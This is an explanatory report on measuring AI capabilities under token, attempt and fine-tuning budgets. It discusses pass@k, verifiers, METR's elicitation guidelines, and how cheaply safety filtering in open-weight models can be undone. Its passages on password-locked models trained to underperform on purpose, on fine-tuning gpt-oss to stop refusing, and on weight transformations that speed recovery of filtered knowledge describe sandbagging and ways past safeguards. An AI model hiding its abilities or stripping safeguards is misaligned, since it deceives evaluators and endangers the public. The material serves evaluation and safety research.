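Longer tasks need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens grew roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, which is steeper than its own data suggest. If tokens grow in proportion to time, an hour-long task takes 60 times as many as a one-minute task, whereas the rule of thumb implies about 1,000 times as many. Either way, a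 fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a tester may wrongly conclude that the model can't do them.

Time horizons depend heavily on the token budget. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best recent models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Estimated progress was also faster at the larger budget. For models released over the past year, The Decoder gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at that budget, compared with 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

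AISI treats a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. It is a lower bound for anyone who can use more tokens. A score at 2.5 million tokens may still accurately estimate what a person with that budget would get, which is enough if the claim is about such a person. But readers often can't tell which budget a score belongs to. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

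Newer models make better use of large budgets. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that many older models soon levelled off on cyber tasks, while recent ones could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. In the 2026 study, newer models also scored clearly higher at the largest budget on most benchmarks, but not on HealthBench. They improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and they used fewer tokens on only some benchmarks.

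It is less clear whether newer models gain more from each additional token. In McFadyen and colleagues' results, the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens was clearly larger for newer models on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little or no larger on the other three benchmarks they analysed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research nonprofit MIRI, reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. Comparing an old model with a new one at a small budget can therefore understate progress, mainly because the new model would have kept improving up to a larger budget.

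### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Testers can also spend tokens on fresh attempts and report pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that repairs the login page 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one good repair in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts can also make a model look very capable when it is only guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94% chance of picking the right answer at least once in ten attempts.

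Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The obvious way is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but this gives an answer that is too low on average. OpenAI's Codex paper introduced a better estimator. Suppose that c of n attempts succeeded. Imagine drawing k of those attempts at random and asking how often the draw contains no success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

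Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. With one success in ten attempts, there are 252 ways to pick five, and 126 of them leave out the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting 10% into the first formula gives only 41%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Each possible draw of five from the ten independent attempts has probability pass@5 of containing a success, so the average over all draws has an expected value of pass@5.

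Testers should calculate pass@k for each problem before averaging. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average success rate and average pass@10 are both 50%. Calculating pass@10 from the average success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.5)^10, would give 99.9%.

The estimator also gives zero whenever all ten attempts fail, but a model with a 1% success rate fails ten times in a row 90% of the time and has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for single attempts in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. They found that when a model had just answered a question wrongly, its true success rate on that question could be almost anything. They trained a small classifier to predict that rate from the model's activations. For Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems, the classifier's predictions of pass@64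 had a mean squared error of 0.013, compared with 0.154 for predictions based on whether one answer was right. A tester with access to the activations could therefore use such a classifier to choose which questions to attempt more times.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. In best-of-n selection, a person or program generates n answers and keeps the one a verifier rates highest, so the result depends on the verifier. In the next table, a model with a 1% success rate makes 100 attempts, and the user takes the first answer the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

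| Verifier | Chance that the user ends up with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 63% |
| Accepts 1 wrong answer in 2,000 | 62% |
| Accepts 1 wrong answer in 20 | 17% |
| None, so the user picks at random | 1% |

More attempts would not help much in the third row, because the share of accepted answers that are correct doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f, that share is p / (p + (1 − p)f), which is 17% here. A verifier that accepts one in 20 wrong answers may be good enough for a model that usually succeeds, but it is of little use for finding rare successes.

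Without a verifier, the user can still sample several answers and choose the most common one. This kind of voting greatly improved PaLM's arithmetic, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one the model gives. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer becomes more likely to win as the number of samples increases.

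In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of software problems in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts, with unit tests to check each one. The best system of the time solved 43% in one attempt. On mathematics problems without an automatic verifier, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when voting or a separate scoring model had to choose the answer, the same increase in attempts raised the share of problems solved only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. These models are now several generations old, so the results are useful mainly as evidence that extra attempts can help much less when there is no reliable way to select the right answer.

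Brown and colleagues also found that repeated attempts can fail at the first step, producing a correct answer. The Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. When the success rate is too low, the attempts may include no correct answer for even a perfect verifier to select.

Selection still makes a large difference with the models of late 2026. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five low-cost models 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and agent work, and counted the cost of choosing an answer as well as writing it. For programming, each model wrote three programs for each of 100 problems. Of the resulting 500 sets, 457 contained a correct program. These are the numbers of correct programs submitted:

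| How the program was chosen | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice needed | 419 |
| The model read its three programs and chose one | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first program if the model made no valid choice | 437 |
| The program that passed most of the examples in the problem statement | 453 |

Letting the model choose among three programs did worse than a single attempt, mostly because the model often failed to return a choice. Running the programs on the examples in the problem statement used no model tokens and identified almost every correct program, though a program can pass all the examples and still fail the hidden tests that decide the score. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, a vote among three answers got 182 of 292 right and the model's own choice got 185, a difference that chance could easily explain.

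Someone with money for repeated attempts may also get better results by buying one attempt from a stronger model. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 with three attempts at each and a choice among the answers, for $0.176 per problem at peak prices. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt at each, for $0.103 per problem. This difference affects which model a criminal with a fixed budget would choose, but not what Flash can do.

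A capability claim should use pass@k only when the reference actor has a verifier good enough to find the rare success. An engineer repairing a login page can check each attempt by running the tests. A novice with 100 different answers to a chemistry question usually has no such verifier, and would have to try the answers out or ask an expert. For the novice, the relevant score is the one obtained when the final answer is chosen by voting or by the model itself.

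### Telling the model that it was wrong

A verifier can also help during a run, by letting the model know that it should keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the success rate rose from a model's first submission to its last, counting a run as a success as soon as any submission was correct. The gains are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
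| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback significantly raised the chance that a run eventually succeeded only on the first two benchmarks. On software tasks, a model can already run its own tests, so being told that it failed adds less. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model has no other way to tell whether its answer is right, and 98% of runs without feedback ended because it kept submitting the same answer.

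The largest gain came on a benchmark where real users are least likely to have such feedback, because anyone who can tell whether an answer to an expert question is right usually knows the answer already. McFadyen and colleagues therefore regard such feedback as most realistic where people can check results by running code or checking a formal proof. They also removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because a model that gets feedback after each guess can try all four options in four submissions.

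Even the gains without feedback include some help that users wouldn't get. The model had no information about which of its answers was correct, but the testers gave it credit for any correct one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change, because models that reached a correct repair kept it.

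### One long attempt or ten short ones

A person with 10 million tokens can spend them all on one attempt (serial spending) or start ten separate attempts with a million each (parallel spending). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the same total budget:

| Benchmark | Total budget, tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Budget from which ten attempts did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
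| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps little unless each attempt is long enough to finish the task. An academic question needs few tokens, so as the budget grows, ten fresh attempts soon outperform one long run in which the model may stick with its first idea. A software repair can take millions of tokens, and starting over discards everything the model has learned about the code.

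The top rows are less impressive than they look because both are pass@10 scores, which assume that somebody can pick out the successful attempt. The HealthBench result also depends on a noisy grader. An attempt counted as a success if it scored above the median, and the grader's scores often differed from those of two stronger models by more than 0.2 on a scale where full marks are 1. A single score that is too high can turn ten failed attempts into a pass@10 success, so part of the 28-point gain may be noise. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often, but that is only true of an average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only about one wrong answer in 2,000, far too few to explain the gain.

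Newer models gained less than older ones from separate attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who always divides the budget the way that suited last year's models could therefore underestimate the new ones. Both ways of spending the tokens fit the same running budget, so a model's capability at that budget is the higher of the two scores.

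### When there is only one try

Sometimes the task limits the number of attempts. The main distinction in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is whether an attacker can return to the starting point after a failure. Someone working on a copy of a file on their own computer can start again as often as they like, so pass@k is the right score. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords keeps a record of each failure, so the single-attempt score is the right one.

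Wei and colleagues gave an attacker 8 hours on one H100 AI chip, a budget of less than $36. They compared five ways to spend this budget, testing an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The unimproved agent succeeded 58% of the time in one attempt. When the attacker could repeat attempts, the best use of the budget raised this to over 81%.

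Letting the model revise its instructions after each failure worked better than any other method, including simply trying again. Pass@k from identical, independent attempts can therefore understate what an attacker would achieve with the same number of tries. Further training and automatic redesign of the harness also helped, but they use compute before the first real attempt and were less attractive on such a small budget. They matter more when the attacker gets only one try. The tasks were easy and the model is old, so the 81% figure doesn't show how current models would perform. Even so, a test that gives a model one attempt with one prompt would miss gains that cost less than $36.

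Extra compute is also harder to use when a model can't undo its actions, as in the agent tasks that Yang and colleagues used. On those tasks, neither comparing several plans beforehand nor reviewing progress along the way improved the average score. With periodic reviews, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of 160 office-style workflows, down from 78 without them. Several of the other models often failed to produce a usable plan, so these results are weak evidence against planning in general.

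However, a locked account protects only one target, and an attacker may not care which company he breaks into. If a model succeeds in 1% of first attempts and he uses it once against each of 1,000 similar companies, he can expect to break into about ten. The single-attempt score is right for a claim about one particular company, but a ministry worried about all 1,000 has to multiply it by the number of targets to get the expected number of break-ins.

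## Fine-tuning by people who hold the weights

Someone who holds a model's weights can also spend part of the search budget on fine-tuning the model before the first attempt. Nobody can block the training examples used by someone who has stolen the weights or downloaded an open model, so a claim about what these people can get the model to do has to state how much fine-tuning it covers.

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

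In supervised fine-tuning, people supply examples of good work, such as a faulty login page followed by a correct repair. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of the repair, then changes the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Each change, called a step, usually uses several examples, and the training may go through the whole set more than once.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many repairs, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so nobody has to write a good repair. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it repairs the page once in 1,000 attempts on average and each round collects 640 attempts, about 53% of rounds will contain no success to learn from. Training on a few mediocre examples before reinforcement learning begins can help by raising the success rate.

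### Units for a fine-tuning budget

People state fine-tuning budgets in several units, and each leaves something out. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested models whose training data contained little about dangerous biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe how they tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on related scientific text. This is the budget of one of their attacks in different units:

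| Unit | Amount | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 24,453 documents, each used twice | Their length and quality |
| Steps | About 9,300 | How much text each step uses |
| Tokens | 305 million | The size of the model |
| Compute | About 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations | Failed trial runs |
| Money for computing | About $50 | The data and the staff |
| Money for data | Up to $200,000 or more | Whether somebody else has already paid |

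The compute figure comes from applying a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each token, to models with 6.9 billion weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate the $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assuming about 10 hours on one H200 chip at $5 an hour. The $200,000 was the cost of making both the documents and a larger collection of data and tests. O'Brien and colleagues guess that an attacker who needed similar data might pay tens of thousands of dollars.

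None of these units measures skill. A person has to run the training software, choose sensible settings and recognise good examples, which may require expertise in the subject. A budget for a novice should therefore specify whether somebody has already published a suitable dataset. Tokens and model size are better than dollars for comparing results across years, because computing prices change.

### Hiding a skill and trying to get it back

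When fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, testers can't tell whether 60% is the most the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding a skill whose level they knew. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

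"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" studies models with about seven billion weights that were trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program.

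Fine-tuning on more examples could not make up for their poor quality. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models came to outperform Llama-7B but often stayed far below their score with the password. Testers may have the same problem when they try to elicit a skill that no available person or model can demonstrate well.

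The examples did not have to cover everything that was hidden. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on programming could unlock mathematics. This often worked even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

Reinforcement learning needed no good examples but was less reliable. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round for 50 rounds, about 32,000 in all, and learned from the best tenth of each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in finding mistakes if the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever found the right answer. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the locked model produced random tokens, as UNIFORM does.

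O'Brien and colleagues later cited this study and four others, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025), as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples is an especially efficient way to elicit hidden skills.

A planted lock is probably easier to undo than a natural gap, though. The locked model may contain a simple switch that checks for the password, and a little training can disable a switch. During the locking, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the model to give good answers whenever it saw the password, so it could already produce them. A model trained on thousands of chemistry papers that has never planned a synthesis may have most of the necessary knowledge but no finished skill to switch on.

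A toy experiment tested one part of this concern by training tiny models to apply a series of functions to four digits. Some models learned the task first and were locked afterwards, while others were locked from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. That is still a small number, but a skill might be hidden in a real model in a more complicated way than in either group.

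These experiments suggest that if testers train a model on good examples and still get poor results, a simple lock is unlikely to be the reason. The testers can't conclude that the model would fail with much more training, since that could teach it the skill from scratch.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before it published their weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong reinforcement learning software, can collect data on the dangerous subject and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. That budget is larger than that of RAND's ten-person gang but smaller than the $10 million of RAND's next category. The paper also assumes that the attacker could not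 train a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI's staff simulated this attacker using the company's own training methods. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity, with tools such as a web browser. Assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

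OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data specifically for that skill. In outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

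Fine-tuning added very little in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing seldom helped with them. The model's failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent. The gain from fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on what the developer has already done.

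They also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). The fine-tuned version was generally the best in biology, but on most tests some existing open model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. They did not fine-tune the rival models, and doing so would probably have raised those models' scores. This omission makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that the release added little to what attackers could already download.

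Other limits of the study could have made the estimate too low. The training sets were fairly small, the harnesses were simple, and nobody restored the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The result is good evidence about an attacker with this budget and mid-2025 methods, but weaker evidence about one who downloads the same weights years later.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. This conclusion about absolute capability matters more in the long run than the comparison with rivals. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly better than the last.

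Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. A survey of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), names gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model its authors knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should treat these tests as a necessary step.

### Stating resistance as a budget

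OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving several datasets. This had little visible effect, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the reduction. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. They trained models on the remaining text and compared them with a model trained on the full dataset.

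The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions but about as well on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning for much longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier researchers had consistently undone those safeguards within several hundred steps.

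The paper's summary gives the resistance as "up to 10,000 steps and 300M tokens". Both figures are rounded. The detailed description gives 305 million tokens, which is about 9,300 steps at the stated 32,768 tokens per step. The attacks ended at this point, so the figures are a lower limit for the attacks tested and don't show how much training it would take to undo the filtering completely. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, which would make the figure an upper limit instead.

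Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a definition that makes such claims precise. Simplified, and with a required score s in place of their limit on the model's error, it is

N(M; A, s) = the fewest steps after which attack A brings model M to score s.

The attack A includes the training method and its settings. A claim about a family of attacks must use the smallest N in the family, just as a cryptographer's security claim must cover the best attack program within the budget. If four attacks still fail after 9,300 steps, N is more than 9,300 for each of them, but a fifth attack may need only 200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably have worked better than theirs.

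"Resists up to N steps of this attack" is a sound form of claim because other people can repeat the attack, compare N with a reference actor's budget, and correct it when they find a better attack. "Tamper-proof" means that no attack will ever succeed at any budget, which is false if the model's weights are public and it can learn the skill at all, because someone with enough data and compute can continue its training. The word also leaves out how easy the model is to change, which might take $50 of further training for one model and $50 million for another.

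The claim should also specify which other methods the attacker may use. The filtered models lacked the removed knowledge but could still use it when it was in the prompt, for example after a web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, could prevent the model from using knowledge supplied this way. But every combination of safeguards they tested failed when they both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant text in the prompt.

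O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount." Anyone able to run 100 steps already has the computer, software and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get.

### What later attacks changed

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had the data. RAND's lone amateur, with $1,000, could afford several such runs, so resistance to a large number of fine-tuning steps may not exclude even a weak actor.

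They then ran their own attacks. They trained models to predict missing parts of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data, and later fine-tuned the models on those proteins until the lost performance came back. The largest model, with three billion weights, matched an unfiltered one after $47 to $79 of computing. At every size, recovery took no more than 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Larger models cost more to restore, which is encouraging for filtering, but a few measurements on models this small don't show what would happen with a leading model. The tests measured predictions about viral proteins in general, not the ability to make a dangerous virus.

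Rosati and colleagues went back to the *Deep Ignorance* models and changed the attack without raising the budget. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, but some learn faster than others during fine-tuning. They converted the filtered model into an equivalent form that learns faster, and the unfiltered model into one that learns more slowly. These are the average scores after 293 steps of training:

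| Model | Questions seen in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, converted to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, converted to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The conversion needs no extra data or training, yet it eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. In the last row, the unfiltered model looked resistant because it learned slowly, although its training had included all the biology. So slow recovery under one attack doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

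Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may provide little or no resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. The filtered model was still six points behind on the new questions, which test knowledge better because a model can memorise questions it has seen. With three runs per model, chance could account for much of that gap. To find out what filtering contributes, testers should also compare both models in whichever form each learns fastest. The original result still holds for the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues used, but it doesn't support a claim about every attack of 9,300 steps.

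Published figures are hard to compare because, as *TamperBench* (2026) reports, studies of resistance to tampering use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. *TamperBench* applied a common set of attacks to open models and found that current safeguards added after pretraining mostly failed.

Filtering has generally done better than such safeguards. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a skill. For models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the filtering took 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning, depending on the filtering method.

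Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to raise resistance further by suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining. Every 50 steps, they trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the documents they had filtered out. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This table shows how many tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

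| Safeguard | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the larger model, suppression increased the required training about twentyfold over filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. But two million tokens is still very little training for a model of this size. It would take under a minute on an H100 chip and cost about four cents at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker use the best training settings for each model, and the token counts leave out the work of finding them. Even if that work cost a hundred times as much as the training, the total would be a few dollars.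 A ratio like "20 times as resistant" helps compare safeguards, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could afford to undo them.

Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning in this test, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted about 300 million. The two studies used different models and filters, and they also defined success differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well it answers questions. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning should therefore state the score an attacker must reach, as well as the budget and the attack.

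Since fine-tuning takes so little computing in all these cases, restricting access to data may protect better than making a model resist a few thousand more training steps. Maiwald and colleagues found that models trained without data on certain virus families generally didn't become good at them by learning about other families, so an attacker would need the missing data. They suggest controlling access to such data, although most of what their own models needed is already public.

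## Checking whether the search was thorough enough

Competent people attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models for over 9,000 training steps without restoring the missing biology knowledge, and another team still found a way to make the same models learn faster. Whatever method testers use, they may have missed a better one, so their best result is only a lower bound on the model's capability at that access level and budget. If the model repairs 40% of login pages with their best method, they can't claim that it is unable to repair 60% without evidence that nobody with the same access and budget would find a much better method.

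That evidence is never proof. In 2024, AISI considered the science too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe. But testers can look for signs that they stopped too early, and if they look properly and find none, the claim that a model cannot do something becomes more credible. How hard they need to look depends on how far the best score falls below the limit. If the limit is 60%, a best score of 15% leaves much more room for missed methods than a best score of 57%.

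METR (2024) set out a procedure in its "Guidelines for capability elicitation", and AISI's researchers were still citing that version in June 2026. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. In its own checklist, AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the tuning, fix egregious failures, and report both the methods that helped and those that didn't.

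### Reading the failed runs

Under METR's guidelines, testers first improve the model's training, prompts and tools on one set of tasks, reading the failures as they go. Then they score it on a separate set and read the failures again. How they treat a failure in the final test depends on its cause:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
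| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after honest attempts to fix it on the tuning tasks |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or leave it after trying to fix it on the tuning tasks |

METR treats a model's failure as spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. For example, the failure is spurious if the model regularly gives up with most of its tokens unused. If the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will need, METR treats the failure as real.

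Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed, and 15 of the 60 failures are spurious. Counting those 15 as failures gives a score of 40%, and counting them as successes gives 55%. Rerunning them after a fix would give a better estimate, but testers who want to support "cannot reach 60%" may not need to, because even 55% is below that threshold. To support a claim that the model *can* do something, they should count only the runs that actually succeeded. Sorting the failures also takes judgement, and METR warns that mistakes can make the estimate too high or too low.

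A token limit is a spurious cause of failure only if it is below the running budget in the claim. If the claim allows 10 million tokens and the harness stops the model at 2 million, testers should raise the limit and rerun the test. If the model uses all 10 million without finishing, it has failed the task at that budget.

METR lets testers stop tuning once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five biggest causes if new types keep appearing. This keeps the work manageable. But if each round of fixes exposes new failures, another round might well raise the score, so a low score at that point is only weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

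Some faults are hard to see in any single run. For example, a company that hosts an open model may compress the weights to save memory, or format prompts wrongly, which makes the model somewhat worse at many tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, recommends trying a few tasks first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. The guide builds on a draft on which the US standards agency, NIST, sought comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It mainly covers tests in which a model answers questions, and refers readers elsewhere for the extra problems of testing agents.

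METR regards a low success rate on easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation. Scores as varied as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task suggest that something is crashing, that the instructions are ambiguous, or that the model can succeed by a lucky guess. To check the elicitation procedure, METR suggests applying it to a familiar model, or to one that shows a skill only when given a password.

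### Whether the score is still rising

If a model's score is still rising when its tokens run out, a user with a larger budget would probably do better. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the average score, in percent, the model has reached by a given number of tokens, and the cap is the largest budget tested. Dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) converts the gain from a doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million has a g of about 5 points.

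By their convention, remaining growth is weak if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. All six models were above this threshold on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had levelled off on HealthBench.

The average TerminalBench score rose by 1.3 points when the budget increased from the usual 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. SWE-Bench Pro gained 0.27 points between 16 and 30 million tokens, or 1 point per tenfold increase. That is at the threshold, with some models above it and others below.

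The convention is too sensitive for small benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a model made 60 runs under each feedback condition, five at each of 12 problems. If only one of those runs first succeeds in the second half of the budget, the score rises by 1.7 points and g is 5.5. One lucky run can therefore decide whether a curve counts as rising, so testers should publish the curve and its uncertainty as well as the verdict.

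A flat curve shows only that more tokens are unlikely to help the method tested. McFadyen and colleagues note that a limit on turns or time can also flatten a curve. A curve can also stay at zero until the budget is large enough for a first success. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 20 million and counted only complete attacks would have measured a slope of zero. Counting each of the attack's 32 steps would have shown any partial progress.

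### Asking another team to try

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to beat their score by much. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, which tests the declaration and gives evaluators who expect the test a reason to search harder.

OpenAI effectively acted as a second team for ARC-AGI-3 when it changed the harness and nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. It had a strong interest in a higher score, and a developer with that interest is a good second team when the first score looks too low. A developer that wants to show its model is harmless has an interest in a lower score.

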